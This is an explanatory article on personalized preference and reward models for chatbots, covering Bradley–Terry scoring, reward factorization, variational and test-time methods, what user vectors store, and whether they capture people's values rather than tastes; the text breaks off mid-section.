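# Personalized preference models as records of individual users' values

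## How software learns preferences from choices

A personalized preference model is a program that predicts which of several answers from an AI system a particular person will like best. Developers fit it to that person's earlier choices and use its predictions to tailor a chatbot's answers to them. People's choices can depend on their politics, morals and temperament as well as their taste in style. A model that predicts those choices well may therefore contain information about all of these, including details the person never told anyone.

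A person might ask a chatbot whether abortion is wrong and be shown two answers side by side, one arguing that the woman's decision should come first and the other that the life of the fetus should. The person reads both and clicks on one, without stating an opinion. The company that runs the chatbot can keep the question, both answers, the click, the time and the person's account.

How much a choice between two AI answers reveals about a person's values depends on the answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 people in the United States rated AI answers on abortion and 19 other disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers written from a rater's own side scored about 0.75 on average, and answers from the opposite side scored below 0.5. Picking one partisan answer over its opposite is therefore a fair clue to a person's position.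 Picking an answer that gives a paragraph to each side reveals much less, because such answers scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal one. Raters also had reasons unrelated to the issue. One liked an answer partly because it was "short and to the point". Because these people rated single answers instead of choosing between two, the figures are only a rough guide to how much one choice reveals, which is probably not much. A system that records many choices across many topics has more evidence of a person's values.

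### From comparisons to scores

A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt (the text a user types in) a person preferred. Developers collect these comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one or explain what makes an answer good. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the companies behind the most popular chatbots rely largely on professional workers for this data. Ordinary users also contribute when ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which they prefer, or when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Other AI models now supply some of the comparisons, although leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

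A comparison records little beyond which answer a person preferred, and that answer may still be incorrect or bad. Some interfaces also let people rate how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers often discard these ratings before training and keep only the choice.

A reward model is a learned function that scores how good a response to a prompt is. To build one, developers usually take a language model, which already converts text into internal numbers, and attach a small extra layer that boils those numbers down to a single score. What connects the scores to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that dates from the 1950s:

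P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that A will be chosen 73 times out of 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95.

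Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer unknown scores from known choices. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the penalties, and a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. After enough comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has compared.

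The predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes none of the predictions, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device, and recommends testing it on comparisons that developers held back from training. The formula also assumes that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, will usually prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only score differences matter. Lambert adds that preferences shift over time, possibly even while someone works through a long batch of comparisons.

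The word "value" can be confusing because it has two meanings here. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in debates about what AI systems ought to do, it means a moral principle. A reward score is not a value in the moral sense, and researchers have to test whether it reflects one.

### From scores to answers

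The simplest way to use a reward model is to rank a language model's answers without changing the language model itself. The language model writes several candidate answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The better-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program makes high-scoring answers more likely in future, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result that perfect training of this kind would reach:

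new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is a number that sets how strongly the reward affects the model's answers. If a language model gives only the two answers from before, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and gives them equally often, setting β to 1 raises the share of A from 50 to 73 per cent. Setting β to 5 raises it to 99 per cent, so a mild preference in the reward model can lead the chatbot to give the same answer nearly every time.

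### One score for people who disagree

Developers have mostly pooled everyone's comparisons and fitted one shared reward model. That works when people largely agree, but it can fail when they don't. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question where 51 per cent of users prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49 per cent of users unhappy every time, while one that gives each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

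Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the shared model needs a score gap of just 0.04 between the two answers to reproduce a 51 per cent preference. A population in which everyone was almost indifferent would produce the same gap, so the score alone cannot distinguish it from a sharply divided population. Barreto and colleagues note that fitting one model in this way amounts to assuming a single user with the average preferences of the whole population. Strong training then amplifies the small gap. With β at 50, the majority's answer appears 88 per cent of the time in the two-answer example.

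Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data, such as who is choosing. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data, with enough comparisons and no restrictions on the scores it can assign, ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating another answer drawn at random. They give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions in the United States. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Because the comparisons record which answer each student preferred but not how much was at stake, the model learns to mention the grant less. This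 helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money to attend college.

Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note that critics say the rule rewards blandness, though a compromise may not be a bad thing on contested questions. In the ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, a one-sided answer averaged about 0.61 when both sides counted equally, well below the balanced answers. People's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of an answer from their own side. But on abortion, conservatives' approval dropped by 26 per cent, and some people objected to hearing the other side at all. The gain from personalising answers therefore seems to vary a lot by topic.

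People disagree about more than politics. In the survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel tips. The answers were designed to differ along known dimensions of personal values. People's choices differed substantially within each country.

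The remedy is to record which rater made each choice. Barreto and colleagues point out that this requires only one extra piece of data, a code for each rater, which need not identify the person. Developers can then fit a per-user reward function, a reward model adjusted to predict one person's choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few comparisons from a new user can be enough to do this. The code also links each person's choices into a history.

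### Embeddings, win rates and AUC

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, a person or some other item, arranged so that similar items get similar lists. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) converted the opening message of each participant's conversations into 768 numbers, and a program then sorted most of the messages into 22 topics by grouping those whose lists were close together. A single number in such a list usually has no meaning that anyone can name. A user vector is a list of numbers that adapts a shared model to one person.

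The win rate is the share of comparisons in which one system's answers beat another's. If people choose a personalised chatbot's answer over the ordinary one in 6 out of 10 comparisons, its win rate is 60 per cent. It measures how much people like the answers, and a high win rate doesn't show whether the system discloses a lot or a little about its users.

To measure disclosure, researchers often use AUC ("area under the curve"), which scores classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups. One such classifier might guess from a user vector whether the user is religious. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the classifier gives two religious users scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-religious users 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks the religious user higher in three of the four possible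 pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. AUC measures ranking and sets no cut-off for calling someone religious, so this does not mean the classifier is right about 75 per cent of people.

### What a company can keep about a user

Someone who talks with a chatbot for a year can leave behind conversations, records of their choices, a written profile and numbers that software has learned about them. A person can read only some of these, and deleting one may leave the rest in place, but discussions of privacy often treat them as the same thing.

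The conversations are the plain text of what the user and the chatbot wrote, and giving feedback can let a company do more with them. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users can opt out of having their chats used for training, but if they then press thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after such a click and removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

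A choice record contains the prompt, the competing answers, the one the person picked and, where a developer wants to personalise, a code for the person. Kirk and colleagues published a large set of similar records that use ratings instead of simple choices. They had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, and asked them to spend some of those conversations on their own values or on something controversial. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to a profile with the person's age, religion, education and a description of their core beliefs in their own words. These participants had agreed to take part in research. A company's log would normally lack such profiles, but it could cover years of choices.

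A written profile, or memory, consists of statements about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes how ChatGPT now reviews a user's past chats in the background and compiles what seems useful for later ones. The user can read and correct the highlights on a summary page. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary is incomplete, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting that memory does not delete the chat.

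A training program turns the choices into learned numbers. The click on the abortion answer, together with every other click the person has made, slightly shifts a user vector, which would look like a row of decimals to someone who opened the file. Deleting the old chats does not by itself change the numbers already computed from them. The written profile and the numbers are both user models, meaning stored information about a user that guides a system's decisions, but only the profile is in a form the user can check.

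What can someone infer from these numbers about a person's politics, morals and character? Who could do so: the company, a government that demands the file, or a stranger who sees only the personalised answers? And which rules bind them? Lawyers must settle whether the numbers are personal data before they can answer that last question. Studies of recommender systems and of chatbots with written memories offer some guidance, but those systems learn from other kinds of data, and only tests on per-user reward functions can answer the first two questions directly.

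## How a reward function is fitted to one person

Few people would ever make enough comparisons to train a reward model on their preferences alone. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tried this with simulated users and needed more than 500 comparisons from a single user to get full performance. Their method, PReF, needed about a twenty-fifth as many. It first learns from many people how preferences tend to differ, so for a new user it only has to estimate where that person falls along those differences.

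### Shared scores and personal weights

PReF relies on reward factorization, which splits a person's reward function into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to that person:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and u is the user. The shared part, φ(x, y), is a short list of scores for the answer, one from each of several base reward functions. The personal part, λ_u, is the user vector, with one weight for each base reward function. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. A large positive weight means the person tends to pick answers that score high on that function, and a negative weight means the person tends to avoid them.

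Suppose there are only two base reward functions, which happen to measure how blunt an answer is and how long it is. Answer A scores one point higher than answer B on bluntness and one point lower on length, so the feature difference between them is (1, −1). A user with the weights (2, 0.5) likes bluntness a lot and length a little. For this user, A's reward exceeds B's by 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. The Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that the user will pick A. For a user with the weights (−1, 2), the reward difference is −3 and the predicted chance of picking A is about 5%.

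The formula allows a base reward function to track more than style, such as whether an answer defends tradition or whether it sides with the individual against the state. The functions that emerge depend on which answers people compared and what they disagreed about.

### Learning the base reward functions

To fit a reward function to one person, developers start with many people's judgments of the same pairs of answers. They arrange these in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. A cell holds 1 if the person picked the first answer and 0 if they picked the second. If people's preferences differ in only a few ways, the table is repetitive, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition can approximate it with two much smaller tables. One has a few numbers for each person, and the other has a few numbers for each pair.

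Shenfeld and colleagues use these numbers as a first guess at the weights and the scores. They then train a small language model to produce the scores from the text, so that it can also score answers nobody has compared. They adjust the weights and the model together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The first guess matters because the weights and the scores multiply each other, and training can settle on many different solutions. When they started from random numbers instead, the quality of the results varied much more between training runs.

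Most collections of comparisons don't have enough overlap for this. In PRISM, the set of rated conversations described earlier, each participant talked about different things. To create overlap, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the participants based on their profiles, and had 50 simulated people judge each pair. They call a large set of overlapping human judgements an important goal for future work.

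Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, arrived at the same design at about the same time and call the shared scores "reward features". They also worked out that with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many comparisons each rater makes, and only adding raters can remove it. For a fixed total number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when every comparison comes from a different, randomly drawn person.

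One shortcut was to take an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices and refit only its last layer to each new person. This predicted people's choices no better than the pooled model did. The features feeding that layer were useful only if training had kept track of who made each choice. The shared half of a factorized model therefore holds information about how the people whose choices trained it disagree, as well as about general quality.

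The base reward functions are not unique. Doubling every score and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does mixing the functions in more complicated ways and adjusting the weights to match. A weight of 2 therefore means nothing without the function it applies to. With the functions, a reader can learn a good deal about what a user's weights mean. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest along each dimension and asked for a label. It returned labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which closely resembled traits they had given their simulated users.

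A collection of user vectors can be informative even without the shared model. Two people with similar vectors in the same system will make similar choices, so someone who had thousands of vectors and knew how some of their owners voted could look for a pattern that predicts how the others vote. Experiments are needed to find out whether such patterns exist.

### Fitting the weights to a newcomer

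When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the base reward functions and fits only the weights, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a few numbers. This takes little compute and, unlike training the base functions, has a single best solution. Barreto and colleagues point out that it could run "locally", so in principle a person's weights need not leave their device.

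In the invented example, a newcomer starts with the weights (0, 0), and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair of answers. The newcomer then picks A from the pair with the feature difference (1, −1). The fitting program moves the weights by

step size × (1 − predicted probability of the chosen answer) × feature difference

With a step size of 1, the update is 1 × 0.5 × (1, −1), so the weights become (0.5, −0.5). The reward difference for the same pair is now 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the predicted probability rises to σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

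If this person's true weights are (2, 0.5), the second weight now has the wrong sign. The person slightly prefers long answers but picked the shorter one because it was blunter, and one comparison cannot show whether bluntness or length decided the choice. A good second question would be a pair in which A is both blunter and longer, with a feature difference of (1, 1). The current weights give a 0.5 probability that the person will choose A. If the person picks A again, the weights move by (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), which brings both closer to their true values.

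To choose a question, PReF finds the combination of weights that the earlier questions leave most uncertain and has a language model write two responses that differ along it. In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Poddar and colleagues also halved the number of questions by choosing the most informative ones, though they tested this on simulated robots and not on chatbots. They note that the most informative questions are often the ones people disagree about. Researchers have used the same idea on recommender systems to uncover private attributes, and a person who answers such a question sees only an ordinary choice between two responses.

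A real fitting program takes many such steps and adds a penalty for large weights, because without it a few perfectly consistent choices would push the weights towards infinity. The weights also don't have to start at zero. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a common set of starting weights from which a few steps are enough to fit most people. It also gives extra emphasis during training to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that the model works for people with unusual preferences too.

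### Results with volunteers and simulated users

The most direct test of PReF on real people involved 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a background in science or engineering. Each volunteer saw a pair of answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 pairs and used the volunteer's choices to fit their weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary response and the other was that response revised to suit the fitted weights. The volunteers did not know that the two halves served different purposes.

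The personalised answers had a win rate of 67 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). But in a breakdown covering 25 participants, some preferred the personalised answer almost every time and others were close to indifferent.

This is good evidence that we can learn something useful about a person from 15 choices, but it isn't evidence about values.

The base reward functions came from 84 simulated users, each played by GPT-4o with two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, all concerning manner, such as verbose or concise, formal or informal, and humorous or serious. The comparison also lacked a useful control, an answer revised to suit somebody else, so some of the 67 per cent may come from the revision itself rather than from the match with the person.

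The gains were larger on the simulated PRISM participants. With ten comparisons per person, PReF's answers beat ordinary ones 80 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for answers that followed instructions the real participants had written for a chatbot. A language model judged the answers, and language models had also made the choices, so the result shows that PReF can recover a simulated person's preferences from few choices, but not that ten comparisons reveal more about real people than their written instructions do.

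With 40 comparisons per simulated person, PReF's accuracy improved little beyond six base reward functions. Six numbers, one weight for each function, can therefore hold most of what the method learned about each person. Real people may well differ in more ways than the people GPT-4o simulated, and a larger set of comparisons could support more weights per person.

Barreto and colleagues also tested reward features on simulated users, but didn't use a language model to play them. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property, giving 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model predicted about 70 per cent of that user's other choices. Two general-purpose models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons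 in their prompts. Adverbs are a useful test case because few people could say whether they have preferences about them, and a method that learns only from choices doesn't require them to know.

### Hidden user variables, and how they can go unused

Variational preference learning (VPL), a method from Poddar and colleagues, uses a second network, called an encoder, instead of fitting weights. The encoder takes a handful of a person's comparisons and estimates a hidden variable, z, a list of numbers representing whatever about that person affects their choices. The estimate is a probability distribution with a mean and a spread for each number, and a wide spread means that the comparisons leave much uncertain. The reward model then scores an answer using the prompt, the answer itself and a value of z drawn from this distribution.

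The two networks train together to predict people's choices well while keeping each person's distribution close to a standard bell curve shared by everyone. Once they are trained, a new user needs no fitting. Poddar and colleagues compare the procedure to a survey in which the person answers two to eight questions and the encoder then produces an estimate in a single pass.

If the reward model predicts choices passably from the prompt and the answer alone, training can satisfy the second goal perfectly by giving every user the same distribution, which defeats the purpose of the method. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in other networks of this type. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found it in VPL.

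A test for encoder collapse swaps the chosen and rejected answers in every pair of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with exactly the opposite preferences. A working encoder should describe these two users very differently. In the successful training runs, the encoder's means changed sign between the two users, while in the collapsed runs it gave both the same description.

Kim and Kim then used a dataset with four types of simulated user, each of which chose answers for one quality, either helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or obedience to instructions. They trained VPL with two language models, each at three strengths of the second goal. In all six cases, none of the numbers in z varied noticeably between users. VPL predicted about 57 per cent of choices correctly, the same as a single reward model for everyone.

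On a dataset with only two types of user, about 90 per cent of the numbers in the user vector z varied at some settings, but VPL's accuracy was still within about a tenth of a percentage point of the single model's. A user vector can therefore differ from person to person and still add almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions.

The remedy, swap-guided preference learning, penalises the encoder during training unless swapped comparisons produce mirrored means. With further changes to the network, it raised accuracy on the four user types to about 62 per cent, and most of the numbers in z became active. The improvement may not be robust. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests on smaller language models, in which the swap-guided method beat a single reward model by less than one percentage point on the same four types. VPL doesn't always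 collapse, since Poddar and colleagues originally reported 61 per cent accuracy for it, against 53 per cent for the single model.

A model can leave its hidden user variables unused, so having a vector for someone doesn't prove that it contains anything about them. Factorized weights are less prone to this failure because the model can't compute a score without them, but they could still end up nearly the same for everyone.

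Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine the two approaches. They object that PReF gives a single best guess for each person, however inconsistent that person's choices were. Their encoder instead estimates a distribution for each person and derives the person's weights from how close the distribution is to a set of shared preference patterns. This lets the system use what it has learned about others when someone has made few comparisons. It also means that part of the resulting profile rests on an assumption that the person resembles other people.

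### Ideal points and learned embeddings

Under reward factorization, someone who likes detail always prefers more of it. *PAL* (Chen and Rege, 2024) uses an older idea from psychology, the ideal point, which allows someone to like detail and still find an answer too detailed. Each answer and each person has a position in a shared space, and the person prefers whichever answer is nearer to them.

To place a newcomer from few comparisons, PAL treats their ideal point as a blend of a fixed number of shared prototypes:

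a_u = P · w_u

The columns of P are the prototypes' positions, and w_u holds the person's share of each one. With three prototypes, a person might be 60 per cent the first, 30 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third. For its comparisons, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses its own version, which scores an answer by multiplying its numbers by those of the ideal point and adding the products, instead of measuring the distance between the two. This is simpler, but it can't represent an answer having too much detail for someone.

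Chen and Rege report that PAL competes with strong alternatives, but in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests it did far worse than both PReF and VPL. It also scored close to chance on *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which pairs good answers that meet one person's particular requirements with good answers that avoid them.

Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can predict many personal preferences simply because they are common. The best model in their tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the topic, without any information about the person. VPL managed 58 to 67 per cent, but the benchmark put it at a disadvantage by having only one question per person, when VPL is meant to learn from several. To find out how much a user vector reveals about a person, researchers have to compare its accuracy with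 that of a good model that has no vector.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model itself on comparisons, making chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) adapts DPO to individuals in a method called P-DPO. The method learns an embedding for each user, made up of numbers that need not correspond to real words, and places it in front of the prompt. The language model then processes the embedding as if it were a few extra words. The embedding can also draw on text about the user, if there is any.

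P-DPO trains on every comparison twice, once under the user's own code and once under the code 0, which stands for a generic user. Someone the system knows nothing about gets the generic embedding. A P-DPO embedding is much larger than a PReF vector because each of the extra "words" has as many numbers as the language model uses for a real one, typically hundreds or thousands. It can hold more detail about a person, but its size alone doesn't show how much it holds.

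### Weights computed at the time of use

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put the person's past comparisons in its prompt and have it infer their preferences. Wang and colleagues tested models trained to do this by reversing the labels in the prompt, so that every answer the person had chosen appeared as rejected. About 86 per cent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the past comparisons, because removing them sharply lowered accuracy on the training data. But they seem to have relied on things like the topics a person asked about and made little use of which answer the person preferred.

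A person's questions can reveal a lot about them even if a model learns nothing from their choices, so the distinction matters for privacy as well as accuracy. A test for personal information in such a system should therefore separate what comes from the questions from what comes from the choices, and reversing the preference labels is an easy way to do this.

Wang and colleagues' alternative is a form of test-time training, in which part of a model changes while it is in use. Their method uses the person's past comparisons to compute temporary "fast weights" for a few layers of the reward model. For each comparison, it adds a term based on the chosen answer and subtracts a matching term based on the rejected one. This resembles the step in the invented example, except that the terms come from the network's internal numbers rather than a short list of scores. The reward model can then score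 new answers without processing the old comparisons again.

Reversing the labels for this method changed 78 per cent of the predictions that had been correct. The method was also the most accurate of those tested. On the two simulated user types, its accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for Cai and colleagues' method and 50 per cent for VPL. On the four types, its accuracy was 64 per cent, which is still far from a reliable account of anyone's preferences.

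A company could delete a person's fast weights after every conversation to protect their privacy. But it would then have to keep the person's past comparisons to compute the weights again, and the comparisons are much easier to read than the weights. To avoid keeping the comparisons, the company would have to keep the fast weights.

### What each method stores

None of these methods specifies how long to keep anything. The table shows what each design needs in order to work for a returning user.

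| Method | What the system keeps for each person | Where and for how long | Readable without the shared model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF and reward features | One weight per base reward function, six or eight in PReF's tests | On a server or the person's device, until the base functions change | Not from one vector alone |
| VPL and swap-guided learning | The mean and spread of z, or the few comparisons that produce them | Usually beside the encoder on a server; the system can recompute z at each visit | z no, comparisons yes |
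| PAL | The person's share of each prototype | On a server or device, until the prototypes change | No |
| P-DPO | An embedding tied to a user code, and any text about the user | Beside the language model, for as long as that version is in use | Embedding no, text yes |
| Test-time training | Past comparisons, or the fast weights computed from them | Fast weights can vanish after use if the comparisons stay | Fast weights no, comparisons yes |
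| Written memory | Statements about the person | In the person's account, until the user or the company deletes them | Yes |

The numbers in the table go out of date when the company retrains the shared model, because new base reward functions or prototypes change what the old weights mean. The company then has to question everyone again or refit their weights from stored comparisons. Refitting is far more convenient, so the company has a reason to keep the raw comparisons even if its personalisation method needs only six numbers. PReF, reward features and P-DPO also learn a vector for each person who supplied the original training data.

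There is little public evidence that chatbot companies use any of these methods on their customers. In 2025, Barreto and colleagues described a single reward model for everyone as "today's prevailing practice". The personalisation OpenAI has publicly described works mainly through written memory, which the language model reads along with the user's question. Companies don't publish everything they do, and one that already logs choices by account would need little more than a shared set of base reward functions to start fitting reward functions to individual users. But almost everything known so far about per-user reward functions comes from research prototypes, and most of the users in that research were simulated.

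## Whether a preference model records values or only tastes

A reward function that predicts someone's choices must contain some information about that person, but that information may be only that they like short answers. Deciding whether it also records the person's values requires some definitions.

### Taste, preference, value and disposition

A preference ranks one thing above another. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues call people's ratings "contextual preferences". They avoid "revealed preference" because economists use that term for a set of assumptions that let them infer preferences from choices.

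A taste is a preference that a person doesn't expect anyone else to share, such as liking tea without sugar. A value is a standard by which the person judges what is right or important, usually in other people's conduct as well as their own. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the person approves of it or has noticed it.

A per-user reward function records dispositions, because it predicts only which answer someone will pick. Dispositions can come from tastes, values, habit or haste, so the same pattern of choices can have several explanations.

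Someone who nearly always prefers short answers probably just has a taste for them, but they might instead think that padding is disrespectful to readers, or be reading in a second language. The preference model's fitted weight on length would be the same in all three cases.

Someone who keeps rewarding answers that condemn abortion probably opposes abortion, although a student preparing for a debate could make the same choices for a week. If the person also rewards answers that oppose euthanasia and embryo research for months, a moral value best explains the choices.

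A harder case is someone who likes a well-argued answer they disagree with. Suppose a supporter of abortion rights picks a careful argument against abortion over a sloppy argument for it. This choice comes from a value, respect for good reasoning. But if the base reward functions track an answer's position and not the quality of its argument, fitting the model will shift this person's weights towards opposing abortion, which is not the value behind the choice.

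### The argument that reward functions record values

The argument has three premises:

1. People's choices between answers to contested prompts depend on their values.
2. Fitting a reward function to those choices preserves that dependence.
3. Someone can interpret the fitted function well enough to say what the values are.

If only the third premise fails, the user may still be unprotected, because a classifier might find patterns in numbers that nobody can interpret.

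### Do choices depend on values?

Many everyday choices seem to have little to do with values. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Clarity came up in 48 per cent of cases, thoroughness in 39 per cent and accuracy in 29 per cent. Many of the prompts were technical, but thoroughness was an especially common reason in conversations about politics.

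These reasons are GPT-4o's guesses about why people made their choices. If someone picked a political answer because they agreed with it, GPT-4o could easily label the reason "thoroughness". Fifty human raters chose GPT-4o's reason from a list more than 70 per cent of the time, but they were also guessing why a stranger had made the choice. Twenty-one categories cover over 89 per cent of GPT-4o's labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues report this figure as the variation in preferences that the categories capture across individuals, but it doesn't measure how much people differ from one another.

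Preferences are much more clearly linked to values when the answers take sides. In the ratings from Stray and colleagues described earlier, people scored answers from their own side far above answers from the opposite side. People may also choose more consistently on subjects they care about. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites survey research in which people gave less stable answers when they lacked strong attitudes. A firmly held value should therefore show up more clearly in a person's choices than a passing opinion, and a model fitted to someone with no real view may record noise as a conviction.

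Another approach is to ask people what matters to them and check whether they give higher ratings to answers that provide it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this with 1,396 PRISM participants, who had scored the importance of qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy before they rated any answers. Nearly everyone wanted accurate and helpful answers. They disagreed much more about whether an AI system should reflect their values, and gave this an average score of 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. The original PRISM study, by Kirk and colleagues, found only weak correlations between these stated priorities and the reasons people later gave for their choices.

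Chen and colleagues first measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity or words of caution for safety. People who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably reward the matching feature more. The average effect was 0.09 points on the 100-point rating scale (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the language model that wrote the answer. This time the average effect was 0.93 points, and it disappeared when they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities. People who care about creativity seem to prefer answers from models that others find creative, though not answers with a more varied vocabulary. So stated priorities are related to choices, but measuring only simple features of the text can miss the connection.

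This is only indirect evidence about moral values, because the survey asked what people want from an AI system, not what they think about abortion or religion. Ratings were also related to style. Of the 12 text features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey did not ask about it. Ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, and the association was stronger in conversations about controversial subjects.

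Style and values can also be hard to separate. Participants who thought it more important for an AI system to reflect their values rewarded length less. Chen and colleagues had not predicted this, so it may not replicate. If it does, even a weight on length is weak evidence of something other than style.

### Conflict within one person

A forced choice can hide a person's values even when those values determine it. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) assume that one person can hold several conflicting values. Their mathematical model separately totals the evidence these values give for option A (s⁺) and for option B (s⁻). The sum s⁺ + s⁻ measures how much the person's values bear on the choice, and the difference s⁺ − s⁻ shows which option they favor overall.

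Suppose a user compares an answer that defends free speech with one that protects a minority from abuse, and cares deeply about both concerns. The evidence might be 0.45 for one answer and 0.40 for the other. A second user compares two recipes for lentil soup and hardly cares, so the evidence is 0.05 for one and 0 for the other. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both users the same preference probability, σ(0.05) ≈ 0.51. The total evidence, however, is 0.85 for the first user and 0.05 for the second. A reward model that depends only on the difference can't distinguish the moral dilemma from the trivial choice.

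Some values also concern a whole pattern of decisions. A user might want a chatbot to be equally tough on left-wing and right-wing politicians. Whether this user wants a harsh answer about one politician depends on how the chatbot treats the others, which a single comparison doesn't show. Flanigan and Si prove that when a value depends entirely on the overall pattern, comparisons of single answers cannot even establish that the person holds it.

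Their examples mostly involve simpler decisions than a chatbot's, such as whom a runaway trolley should spare, and they tested the part about conflict on simulated people. They don't reject comparisons. In their simulations, it took considerably fewer questions to learn people's preferences when people could say they were torn or indifferent. They also suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

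### Evidence from ratings and moral judgements

The best evidence that software can extract values from a person's judgements comes from outside per-user reward models. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. A second language model then predicted the person's other ratings from this "value profile" alone. The researchers measured the information in a profile by how much it reduced the average penalty for wrong predictions:

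information = penalty without the profile − penalty with the profile

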